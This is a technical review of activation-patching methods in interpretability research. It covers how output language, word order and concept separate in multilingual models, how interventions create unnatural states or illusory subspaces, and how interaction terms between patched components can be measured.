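In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) confine the output language to a small subspace as far as possible. Their prompts for Llama 3 8B list word pairs such as "water → eau" without naming a language, so the model must infer from the examples whether to answer in French or Spanish. Tang and colleagues patched the last token at layer 30 of the 32-layer model.

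To estimate the subspace, they stored the last-token latents of *n* prompts as the rows of a matrix *H* and the corresponding desired outputs as the rows of *Y*. They then decomposed the cross-covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n} H^\top Y = U \Sigma V^\top$$

and kept the directions in *U* that accounted for 98 percent of the sum of squared singular values. This gave 92 of the 4,096 dimensions. They patched these dimensions, the whole latent and the remaining 4,004 dimensions:

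| Part replaced | French accuracy after a patch into a Spanish prompt | Lost accuracy recovered | Switched from French to Spanish | Switched from Spanish to French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole latent | 52.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 92 dimensions | 29.6% | 40.5% | 66.7% | 65.3% |
| Other 4,004 dimensions | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy with ordinary French prompts was 73.0 percent. The last two columns come from a separate test that counts how often the answer follows the inserted language. Under the formula for a subspace patch, switching from Spanish to French is the same replacement as in the first test, so the gap between 29.6 and 65.3 percent must come from the choice of examples or the scoring. Neither figure alone reliably measures how much language information the subspace holds.

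Just over 2 percent of the dimensions had a large effect, and the other 98 percent had almost none. In another test, on factual relations, the learned subspace redirected 58.8 percent of answers, while a random subspace of the same size redirected 2.3 percent. This suggests that the subspace's size does not explain its effect.

But both runs always translated the same English word, so the experiment varied only the language. At layer 30, the latent largely determines the next word, and the 92 dimensions could contain information about "eau" in particular as well as about French in general. One could check this by patching the 92 dimensions from a French prompt about "dog" into a Spanish prompt about "water". If they carry only the language, the output should still be "eau", not "chien". Patching the remaining dimensions instead should change the concept but keep the language Spanish, giving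 "perro". Until someone tries this, the result doesn't establish separate subspaces for language and concept.

The weekday experiment by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues came closer to such a test because it swapped the day and the number separately, but all its prompts were in English.

### Separating word order from language

The language of an answer also determines its grammar, and *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tests whether the two come apart. In one example, the target prompt translates "I saw the green car" from English into French and stops at "J'ai vu la". The source prompt translates "I saw the red chair" into Dutch and stops at "Ik zag de". French puts the noun first here ("voiture verte"), while Dutch puts the adjective first ("rode stoel"), so the next word shows the word order as well as the language and concept. Patching Llama 3 8B one layer at a time gave four different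 answers:

| Patched layer | Answer | Word order | Language | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 13 | "voiture" (car) | French | French | GREEN CAR |
| 14–16 | "verte" (green) | Dutch | French | GREEN CAR |
| 17–18 | "groene" (green) | Dutch | Dutch | GREEN CAR |
| 19 and above | "rode" (red) | Dutch | Dutch | RED CHAIR |

The study repeated this with three kinds of construction in Llama 3 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT. For each combination of model and construction, it reports the layer, averaged over languages, at which each mixed answer gained the most probability. Word order came before language in eight of the nine combinations, and the concept came last in all nine.

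The evidence for a separate word-order stage is weaker than this count suggests. An answer with the source prompt's word order but the target prompt's language and concept gained at most 10 percentage points on average. In mGPT the gain was between 0 and 2 points, so its three combinations are weak evidence about the order of the stages. The exception was Llama 3 on sentences with a subject, verb and object, where word order and language both peaked at layer 14, but only when the patch replaced an object-first order with a verb-first one. In the opposite direction, language peaked at layer 16. Aya Expanse also switched both properties at the same layer, 15, in a French–Dutch example, although word order came first in its averages.

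Whenever the source and target prompts differed in word order, they also differed in language, so what arrives at layer 14 could be an early part of the language signal. To test this, the study patched single heads in Llama 3, averaging the output of one head in layer 14 over prompts for one output language and inserting the average into prompts for another. If the head encodes word order, then with French as the target, an average from Vietnamese, which also puts the noun first, should change little, while one from German should favour the adjective. The balance between noun and adjective did generally shift more when the word orders differed, and the balance between languages barely changed.

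The effects were small, as expected from a single head, and they disappeared in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse when German was the target language. The head's average outputs did not cluster by word order. So the head can influence word order across languages without using one common direction for each order, and a search for such a direction would have missed this influence.

The separation goes in only one direction. The patches changed the word order and kept the language, but none changed the language and kept the target prompt's word order, which would have produced the Dutch noun "auto". "Verte" also may not reflect a grammatical rule. Both prompts have the same input language, so the patch might just determine which input word the model translates next.

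### Swapping features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most complete set of swaps comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They then used features, which resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, to change one part of the question at a time:

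| What changed | Where the features were | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, from antonym to synonym | last token, middle layers | a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand, from "small" to "hot" | the word for "small", early features | the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | last token, first few layers | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

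The new features for the operation and operand swaps always came from an English prompt, yet they also worked in French and Chinese. The language swap left the operation and operand unchanged. Operand and language therefore pass the test, since each can be changed without changing the other on the same question. The operation can also be changed separately.

However, these swaps all concern only one question about "small" in three languages. The intervention was also much stronger than anything in the ordinary runs. The answer changed from an antonym to a synonym only when the synonym features reached about four times their normal activation, and the researchers used six times. A model may respond sensibly to such a vector even if it never produces one itself.

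The language swap also differs from those in translation experiments in that no prompt named an output language, so the model had to recognise it from the surrounding text, including the opening quotation mark. The replaced features respond to such cues. This may be why changing the first few layers was enough, while in Gemma the switch to English took effect only around layer 16 and feature edits there failed. The models, features and prompts all differ, so a direct comparison would need the same edits on both kinds of prompt.

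Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active in the English, French and Chinese prompts, but only 10 were among the influential features in all three. The features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones. In translated paragraphs, the middle layers shared more features across languages than the first and last layers did. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later found more overlap for the last sentence of a paragraph than for the first, which they attribute to a fuller understanding of the text.

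The method also can't trace changes in where attention heads attend, which seem to be how the antonym features lead to "large" in the French prompt. The swaps show that the model can apply the operation in any of the three languages, but not how it gets from "small" to "large".

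## Checking whether the patched state is one the model could form

Researchers use activation patching to learn how a model works when it isn't patched. When a last-token patch produces "limone", they conclude that the model ordinarily handles the output language separately from the concept. This conclusion assumes that the patched state resembles states the model reaches on its own. If it doesn't, the later layers may produce the expected answer through a computation they never perform on ordinary prompts.

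### How language and concept patches depart from ordinary runs

Patching puts a latent from one prompt among latents from another. After a last-token patch, a latent with the Italian instruction follows five solved pairs that end in Chinese. Each part can occur naturally, but no ordinary prompt produces the combination. This matters because the effect of one component can depend on the state of others, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. In a concept patch, the model also can't adjust the latent for "Buch" to its new context, because the patch overwrites it after every layer.

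Averaging adds two further departures. The average of several vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves unless they all point the same way. For *k* vectors of length one with a cosine similarity of *c* between each pair, the length of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}},$$

which is 0.82 for five vectors and *c* = 0.6. Such a short latent is unusual. According to *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024), latents from the same layer have roughly the same length in all the models it examined, including Llama 2.

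However, the length itself should make no difference in Dumas and colleagues' mean patch. Llama 2 rescales each latent to a standard length before the attention heads and the MLP use it. Since the patch overwrites the latent after every layer from *j* upward, no layer's output is added to a vector that is too short. Multiplying all the inserted averages by 1.2 would change the answer only through rounding.

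Averaging does change the composition of the latent. In the example, the part that all five vectors share makes up 60 percent of each one's squared length but 88 percent of the average's. After rescaling, attention heads receive a stronger shared signal than any single word would give them. This may be one reason the mean patch works better than a patch from one language. The shared part includes the concept and whatever else the source prompts have in common.

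The other departure arises because Dumas and colleagues average separately at each layer. Suppose that a latent is a single number and that a layer doubles it if it is positive and otherwise leaves it unchanged. An input of 1 becomes 2, and an input of −1 stays −1, so the outputs average 0.5. But the inputs average 0, and the layer would leave 0 unchanged. The mean patch would insert 0 before this layer and 0.5 after it, a sequence the layer could not produce. A concept patch from a single prompt avoids this because all its latents come from one run.

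### Harmless and pernicious departures

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions create unnatural states. It first gives a geometric argument that replacing a single coordinate can create one. If natural latents fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin, then (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both natural. Replacing the second coordinate of (*r*, 0) with that of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates rules out such cases.

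They then tested three methods of editing latents in language models: adding a mean difference, reconstructing latents with a sparse autoencoder, and patching a learned subspace. With each method, the edited latents were farther from natural latents than two sets of natural latents were from each other. They did not test whole-latent patches. Of the three methods, adding a mean difference is the closest match to the translation experiments, where Qian and Scherrer used it to switch the output to English.

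An unnatural state doesn't always matter. If a weight matrix *W* multiplies the latent *h* and an edit adds a vector *v* with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$, so the edit doesn't affect that computation. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output under the intervention. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the model normally sets the output language in this way, but not the claim that a patch can control the language.

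Their example is a small network that assigns a latent of four numbers to class A if its score is positive. The score is the sum of three units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The intervention adds the mean difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to latents of class B:

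| Latent | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits give the expected answer, A, but the first does so through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural latent. Someone who saw only the answers would still count the first edit as confirmation.

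The same network shows how a mean patch can fail. The average of the two class A latents is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the network doesn't recognise it even though it recognises each latent separately. If the mean patch had failed in Llama 2, thresholds of this kind could have been the reason, so the failure would have been only weak evidence for entangled coding.

Grant and colleagues also describe dormant changes, in which an edited latent leads to the expected answer in one context but not in another. Ruling these out would require testing every context, which isn't feasible.

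For subspaces found by training, Grant and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between the patched latent and an average of natural latents with the intended combination of properties. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. On synthetic data, the divergence was 0.007 after training with this penalty alone, compared with 0.032 after training on behaviour alone, and the learned subspaces transferred better to new classes. They caution that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

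Although a whole-latent patch involves no training, we can still compare the patched state that yields "limone" with its natural counterpart, the last-token latent of an ordinary prompt asking for "citron" in Italian.

### Testing detectors on planted pathways

Methods for detecting pernicious departures are hard to evaluate because nobody knows which successful patches in a real model worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose a verb form after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" or a pronoun after "The king from Paris said that". The planted units are inactive on all the benchmark prompts, so the models' ordinary answers stay the same. If a successful intervention stops working when these units are turned off, it worked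 through the wrong mechanism.

Across 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions, Liu and Chen scored detectors by AUROC. This is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range over models, tasks and pathway types:

| Detector | Pathway drives single neurons out of their normal range | Every neuron stays in its normal range |
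|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural latent | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Restricting later neurons to their normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after projecting onto nearby natural states | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The distance measure was often worse than guessing at identifying genuine successes, because successes that came through the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural latents. Liu and Chen suggest this happens because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger change.

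The other two detectors examine the later layers. They rerun the patched model while keeping MLP neurons within their range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This works well if the pathway involves unusual values of individual neurons. If only the combination of values is unusual, the results vary widely, and on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5 7B no detector was reliably better than chance.

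The most relevant result for translation concerns whole-latent patches in the unmodified models. The patched positions included the last token and an earlier word, as in a concept patch. Out-of-range activity did not account for more than a typical margin of preference in any of the successful patches. On models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes of the visible kind, but at most 2.6 percent of those with every neuron in range. It would also miss a pathway through attention, because it covers only MLP neurons at the final position. Still, whole-latent patches passed the one large test of this kind, although the test did not include translation or averages over languages.

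### The subspace illusion

Patches of a single direction or subspace carry a more specific risk. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose that a direction combines two perpendicular parts. One part is disconnected: it differs between the source and target prompts, but no later computation uses it. The other part is dormant: it could change the output, but it has the same value in both prompts. Patching this direction has the following effect:

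1. The source and target latents have different values along the direction, entirely because of the disconnected part.
2. The patch shifts the target latent along the whole direction by this difference, which moves the dormant part too.
3. Later layers ignore the change in the disconnected part but respond to the change in the dormant part.
4. The output changes as though the patch had replaced the property of interest, although the model normally transmits that property in some other way.

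A network with three hidden numbers is enough to show this. For an input *x*, it computes the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*) and then the output

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Only $h_3$ transmits the input. $h_1$ is disconnected, and $h_2$ is dormant because it is always zero. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their values along this direction differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$. Moving the second state by that amount gives

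$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the patch had replaced $h_3$, but $h_3$ is still 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model has to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John hands milk to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has a desired effect. Here, the desired effect was to make the model behave as if the names were in the opposite order. The table shows how much each patch at layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 percent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

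| Location | DAS direction | Without its disconnected part | Everything at this location |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. The disconnected part of this subspace is defined only approximately, as the directions that the three most important later attention heads don't use when deciding where to attend.

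### The reply and the state of the dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that natural latents generally vary in directions that the next computation ignores, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part too. In the three-number network, they apply the test to $h_3$. After they remove the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1), the patch has 20 percent of its full effect, moving the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the direction that transmits the input.

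The result of this calculation depends on whether the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is rescaled. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch the whole line on which it lies, which amounts to rescaling it to length one. With rescaling, the output does reach 5. It also reaches 5 for the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, because a network with one output has only one line in its hidden space that affects that output. The small network therefore illustrates how the problem arises but can't be used to check whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones.

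Wu and colleagues object that the GPT-2 effect is too small. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a single component that removes nearly half of the preference is significant. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return that pair's answer.

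The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues reproduced both the strong direction in the residual stream and the weak one in the MLP, and they expect directions like the weak one to be common. The groups disagree about whether such a direction is a misleading artefact or reflects how the network distributes information.

Liu and Chen's results give some support to each side. When they planted easily detectable pathways, DAS found them. On the pronoun task, more than half of the margin came from the planted units in 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes. In unmodified Pythia 6.9B, they trained DAS directions that avoided both the latent's main direction of variation and the direction DAS had found before. These still produced 2,232 successes, none of which relied on out-of-range activity, which fits the view that the real signal is spread over many directions. In unmodified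 Qwen2.5 7B, however, about 30 percent of such successes on the verb task relied on out-of-range activity. High accuracy alone is therefore not enough to show that the model normally uses a trained direction, but there is also no evidence that most such directions are artefacts.

Copying a whole latent from one prompt avoids this particular problem. The illusion requires a patch that changes the dormant part to a value it doesn't have in the source run, and a complete copy gives every part its source value. The residual stream also contains everything the model has computed so far at that position, so no earlier result there can bypass the patch. The basic swaps that produce "limone" and "书" are therefore much safer than patches that use the 92-dimensional language subspace of Tang and colleagues or a mean difference. An average of latents falls in between because it replaces the whole target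 latent but isn't a copy of any natural one.

### Checks for the translation experiment

The simplest check is to restore the patched vector to its usual length. Qian and Scherrer did this for their rescaled mean, and *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) applies the same correction to every edited latent. The correction matters when a patch inserts an average at a single layer, because the outputs of later layers change a short vector too much. If the result remains after the correction, the length did not cause it. Rescaling should have no effect in the mean patch over all later layers, so any clear change there would point to an error in the code. A vector of normal length can still have an unnatural direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that two methods that both preserve length affect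 output quality differently.

One can also compare how far an inserted latent is from natural latents with how far natural latents are from each other. An unusually large distance is a reason to look more closely, but a small one is weak evidence that the model could form the latent. The five vectors with pairwise cosine 0.6 are 0.89 apart, while their average is 0.57 from each of them, so the average would pass this test even if no prompt could produce it. Comparing later layers of the patched run with those of an ordinary run is more informative. For the mean patch, the ordinary run would be one that translates "livre" into Chinese. If attention patterns and neuron activity match, the patched run is unlikely to be using a new pathway through those components.

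Shuffling the concepts in the mean patch tests whether the averaged latents need to encode the same concept. One could keep the latent for "Buch" and replace the other four with latents for four different concepts in the same languages. The resulting mean would still mix languages and be inconsistent across layers, but only one of its parts would encode BOOK. If "书" remained just as probable, the original result would not show that the five languages share a code. If "书" became less probable, that would show that the other latents had contributed information about BOOK, but not that the model reads this information through a pathway it ordinarily uses.

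Patching one layer instead of a range removes the inconsistency between layers, since the model then computes all the later layers from the patched one. If inserting an average only at layer 10 still produced "书", this would show that later layers can process the average. A failure would be ambiguous, because the rest of the word "citron" might restore LEMON. To avoid this, one could insert the average into an ordinary prompt that contains "livre", let the later layers process it there, and copy the resulting latents into the target prompt. Neither test can show that the model would form the average on its own.

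The last check is whether the model's unrelated abilities survive the patch. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) notes that when edits push latents away from their natural length or direction, the text becomes less fluent and more repetitive. A patched model should therefore still close the quotation mark, start the next line in the right format and translate further words correctly. The definitions that Dumas and colleagues obtained from averaged latents are good evidence here, because a badly damaged run would be unlikely to produce a coherent description of a book. But fluent text rules out only general damage, since the text would be just as fluent if a hidden pathway delivered the right concept.

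## Testing whether language and concept interact

The patches described so far show that a model's output language or concept can be changed while the other stays the same. If the two are independent, changing the concept should also have the same effect whichever language the model is answering in. An experiment that changes one factor at a time can't test this, because it never measures the effect of one change when the other has also been made.

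Suppose that changing the concept alone raises a score by 3 and changing the language alone raises it by 0.5. Changing both might raise it by 3.5, by 6 or not at all, and the two separate results are compatible with any of these. The late last-token patches that produce "libro" change both factors, but they copy an answer that the source run has mostly computed, so they don't show how later layers combine a concept and a language that arrive separately.

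### Restoring and disrupting patches

Even when an experiment varies only one component, the result can depend on the rest of the run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that responds to two others, A and B. A restoring patch copies a component's output from an intact run into a corrupted one, and a disrupting patch does the reverse:

| How C works | Restoring only A | Disrupting only A |
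|---|---|---|
| needs A and B | no effect | C fails |
| needs A or B | C works again | no effect |

In a circuit where C needs both A and B, restoring only A doesn't restore C because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, disrupting A doesn't disrupt C because B still works. A researcher who used only one kind of patch would therefore miss A's role in one of these two circuits.

Restoring a component's output also restores the effects of everything earlier that contributed to it. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Disrupting patches identify the head, the neuron and both words as necessary. Restoring patches identify only the neuron, because its output in the intact run already reflects the head and both words.

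A translation patch both introduces information and removes it. When a latent with the Italian instruction replaces one with the Chinese instruction, the rise of "limone" shows that the Italian latent is sufficient in this context. The fall of "柠檬" is weaker evidence that the Chinese latent was necessary, because the Italian signal may have outweighed a Chinese signal from elsewhere. Patching in a latent from a prompt that requests no language would test necessity without adding a competing language signal.

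### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the exact difference between the two kinds of patch. Let *Y*(*r*, *m*) be the model's score for the correct answer. The first number shows which prompt the rest of the model is processing, and the second shows which prompt the patched component's output comes from, with 1 for the intact prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)}_{\text{disrupting}} = \underbrace{Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)}_{\text{restoring}} + \text{INT},$$

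$$\text{INT} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).$$

They call the restoring effect the pure indirect effect because it measures what the component contributes while everything else stays corrupted. INT, the interaction, is how much this contribution changes when the rest of the model runs on the intact prompt. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, INT is 1 when C needs both A and B, and −1 when either alone is enough.

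Transformers are prone to such interactions because the residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers then process the two together. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in what bypasses it, and $\Psi$ the function that later layers compute from their sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert \, \lVert\delta_B\rVert \, \max \lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert.$$

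The last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ in the region between the four runs. For $\Psi(z) = z^2$, starting from 0, changes of 1 and 2 give an interaction of 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. Halving both changes reduces the interaction to 1. If $\Psi$ is linear in this region, there is no interaction, however large the changes are.

Disrupting and restoring rank attention heads much more alike when the prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings in GPT-2 small and found a rank correlation of 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For the task of naming the person John hands something to, the correlation was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names, none of them repeated. With unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and on a task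 about completing a later year it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

One example of such a disagreement is a head that copies the correct name to the output. Restoring it increased the model's preference for the correct name by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did, but disrupting it reduced that preference by only 0.29. The interaction of −2.28 almost cancelled the head's effect, and the head fell from first place to twelfth.

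In Dumas and colleagues' experiment, the prompts differ in concept, input language and output language. The patched latent and its surroundings therefore both change a great deal, so a large interaction is possible. The bound doesn't show that there is one, since later layers could be nearly linear between these states. The bound also applies to a component and its bypass at one position, whereas a whole latent interacts with latents at other positions, but the formula for INT carries over unchanged. The effect of inserting BOOK into a French–Chinese prompt may differ from its effect in another context.

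Making the prompts more similar would reduce the interaction. But prompts that share a concept or an output language can't produce four distinguishable answers, so measuring the interaction makes more sense than avoiding it.

### Interactions that single patches miss

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out which interactions remain hidden when researchers patch one component at a time. They describe two components, where A feeds into B, by one number each, *a* and *b*. Without a patch, *a* has the value $a_0$. Patching A lets B recompute, and if B depends linearly on A, the pair moves along a line $b = ma + c$. Patching B leaves *a* at $a_0$. Single patches reach only these two lines, and the term

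$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero on both of them. No single patch can therefore reveal whether the output contains this term.

For instance, let *a* and *b* both start at 0 and let B copy A, so that *b* = *a*. One model outputs *a* + *b*, and another outputs *a* + *b* + *a*(*b* − *a*). Patching *a* to 1 also changes *b* to 1, so both models output 2. Patching *b* to 1 leaves *a* at 0, so both output 1. Patching *a* to 1 and *b* to 3 in the same run distinguishes the models, because the first outputs 4 and the second outputs 6.

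Single patches leave more undetermined as the number of components grows. A general cubic polynomial in two variables has ten coefficients, and single patches through linear connections leave three independent combinations of them undetermined, or 30 percent. With five components, the undetermined share is 71.4 percent. Single patches miss less when B depends on A through other kinds of connections. With a normalization step, the simplest term they miss has degree five, and with a softmax, they miss no polynomial term.

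Real connections are never exactly linear. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, single patches could in principle detect every cubic term. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction term was more than ten times larger in mean square when Kadu and colleagues patched both components than when they patched only one. So single patches provide some evidence about interactions in trained models, but usually much less than joint patches.

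Their direct test needs four runs. Let *u* and *v* be new outputs for A and B, and let 0 stand for the original output of each:

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

If *T* is zero, B has the same effect before and after A changes. Ordinary single patching generally includes neither of the first two runs. In *Y*(*u*, 0), the researcher changes A and holds B at its original output, so B cannot recompute.

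Kadu and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. The model's "name mover" heads copy a name to the output, and its "S-inhibition" heads make the name movers attend less to the repeated name. In the median run, changing an S-inhibition head altered a name mover's effect by an average of only 2.62 percent of its typical size across the states tested. The largest change in each run had a median of 17.4 percent. A replication on 24 new prompts met both preregistered limits on the size of these changes in all eight sentence templates.

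Kadu and colleagues can't say whether the heads of interest interact more than arbitrary heads do, because only 111 of 268 control runs gave a contrast more than ten times larger than numerical noise, compared with all 281 runs on the heads of interest. They therefore treat the result as exploratory. S-inhibition heads are also thought to act mainly by changing what the name movers write, and the test excludes this effect by holding the name mover's output fixed. This may be one reason the departure is so small in a circuit where Vaidyanathan and colleagues found large interactions.

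Kadu and colleagues also tried to predict the contrast without running the joint patches. They fitted a cubic model to the results of the single patches. Its median error was 7.45 logits (the language model's scores before the softmax), while predicting zero gave an error of 0.010. Because extrapolation from single patches can be badly wrong, an experimenter has to run the joint patches.

### A four-run test for translation

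Neither paper studies translation, but the same contrast can be applied to language and concept patches in a translation task. The experiment below is a proposal, and its results are invented. To change the concept, one inserts latents for BOOK at "citron", the word to be translated. To change the language, one inserts a latent from a prompt that asks for Italian at the last token after layer 13, where Llama 2 7B already has the output language but not yet the concept.

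The outcome should measure the concept regardless of the language in which the model expresses it. One suitable choice is the log-odds of BOOK against LEMON, with the probabilities summed over Italian and Chinese:

$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{BOOK}^{\text{IT}}) + P(\text{BOOK}^{\text{ZH}})}{P(\text{LEMON}^{\text{IT}}) + P(\text{LEMON}^{\text{ZH}})}$$

The sums matter because "libro" should become probable only when the model has both BOOK and the Italian instruction, so the probability of that word alone would show an interaction in any model that translates correctly. Suppose each answer's probability is proportional to $e^{\alpha_C + \beta_\ell}$, where $\alpha_C$ depends only on the concept and $\beta_\ell$ only on the language. The language terms then cancel, leaving $Y = \alpha_{\text{BOOK}} - \alpha_{\text{LEMON}}$, so a language patch that changes only the $\beta$ values has no effect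 on $Y$.

The latents should come from prompts that don't favour a particular result. A German–Spanish prompt is a better source for the BOOK latents than a German–Italian one, whose latents might work better with the Italian instruction because they share its context. The Italian latent should come from a prompt about a third concept, such as CLOUD, in case a trace of the concept has already reached the last token. In the run that changes only the concept, the experimenter must set the last-token latent after layer 13 to its value from the ordinary target run. Otherwise the model would recompute it with BOOK at the earlier position, and the run would differ from the combined one in more than the language instruction.

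Suppose that the four runs give these values of *Y*:

| | Chinese instruction | Italian instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LEMON at the word | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| BOOK at the word | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Patching in the BOOK latents raises *Y* by 3.0 under the Chinese instruction and 5.5 under the Italian one, which multiplies the odds of BOOK relative to LEMON by about 20 and 245, respectively. The contrast is 7.0 − 4.0 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5. The language patch alone also raises *Y* by 0.5, although under full independence it should leave the concept score unchanged. Only the differences between values matter in this example. In a real experiment, the unpatched value should be well below zero because the target prompt asks for LEMON.

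A contrast of 2.5 could have more than one cause. The model might distinguish all concepts more sharply in Italian than in Chinese, perhaps because it is better at Italian, in which case the contrast should be positive for most pairs of concepts. A contrast that was large for some pairs and negative for others would point to representations specific to a concept in a language. Averaging over pairs could hide this pattern, because contrasts of 2 and −2 average to zero. It is therefore better to report the contrast for each pair and the root mean square over pairs, and to decide in advance what counts as small.

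The choice of scale also affects the result, since the same change in log-odds can change a probability by very different amounts. If the four runs had log-odds of −4, −2, −2 and 0, their contrast would be zero, suggesting independence. The corresponding probabilities are 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.5, and their contrast is 0.28, suggesting an interaction.

### Additive outputs and additive latents

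A contrast of zero would show that language and concept have additive effects on the output. It would not show that each latent is the sum of a concept term and a language term, because either kind of additivity can hold without the other.

Suppose that a latent stores the concept in one coordinate, *c*, and the language in another, *l*, each 0 or 1. This coding is perfectly additive, but a later unit that computes max(0, *c* + *l* − 1) would output 1 when both coordinates are 1 and 0 otherwise, which gives a contrast of 1. Conversely, later layers could produce additive outputs from latents that are mostly specific to one language by adding up the evidence from separate coordinates for each language, as in the earlier argument about averages.

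Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that additive coding can occur with or without interactions. They studied 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, with each variable in its own subspace, at right angles to the others. In 99 of these models, no component showed a measurable interaction, but the other 30 had interactions. These can arise when one operation uses two variables that both change, for example to compare two counts.

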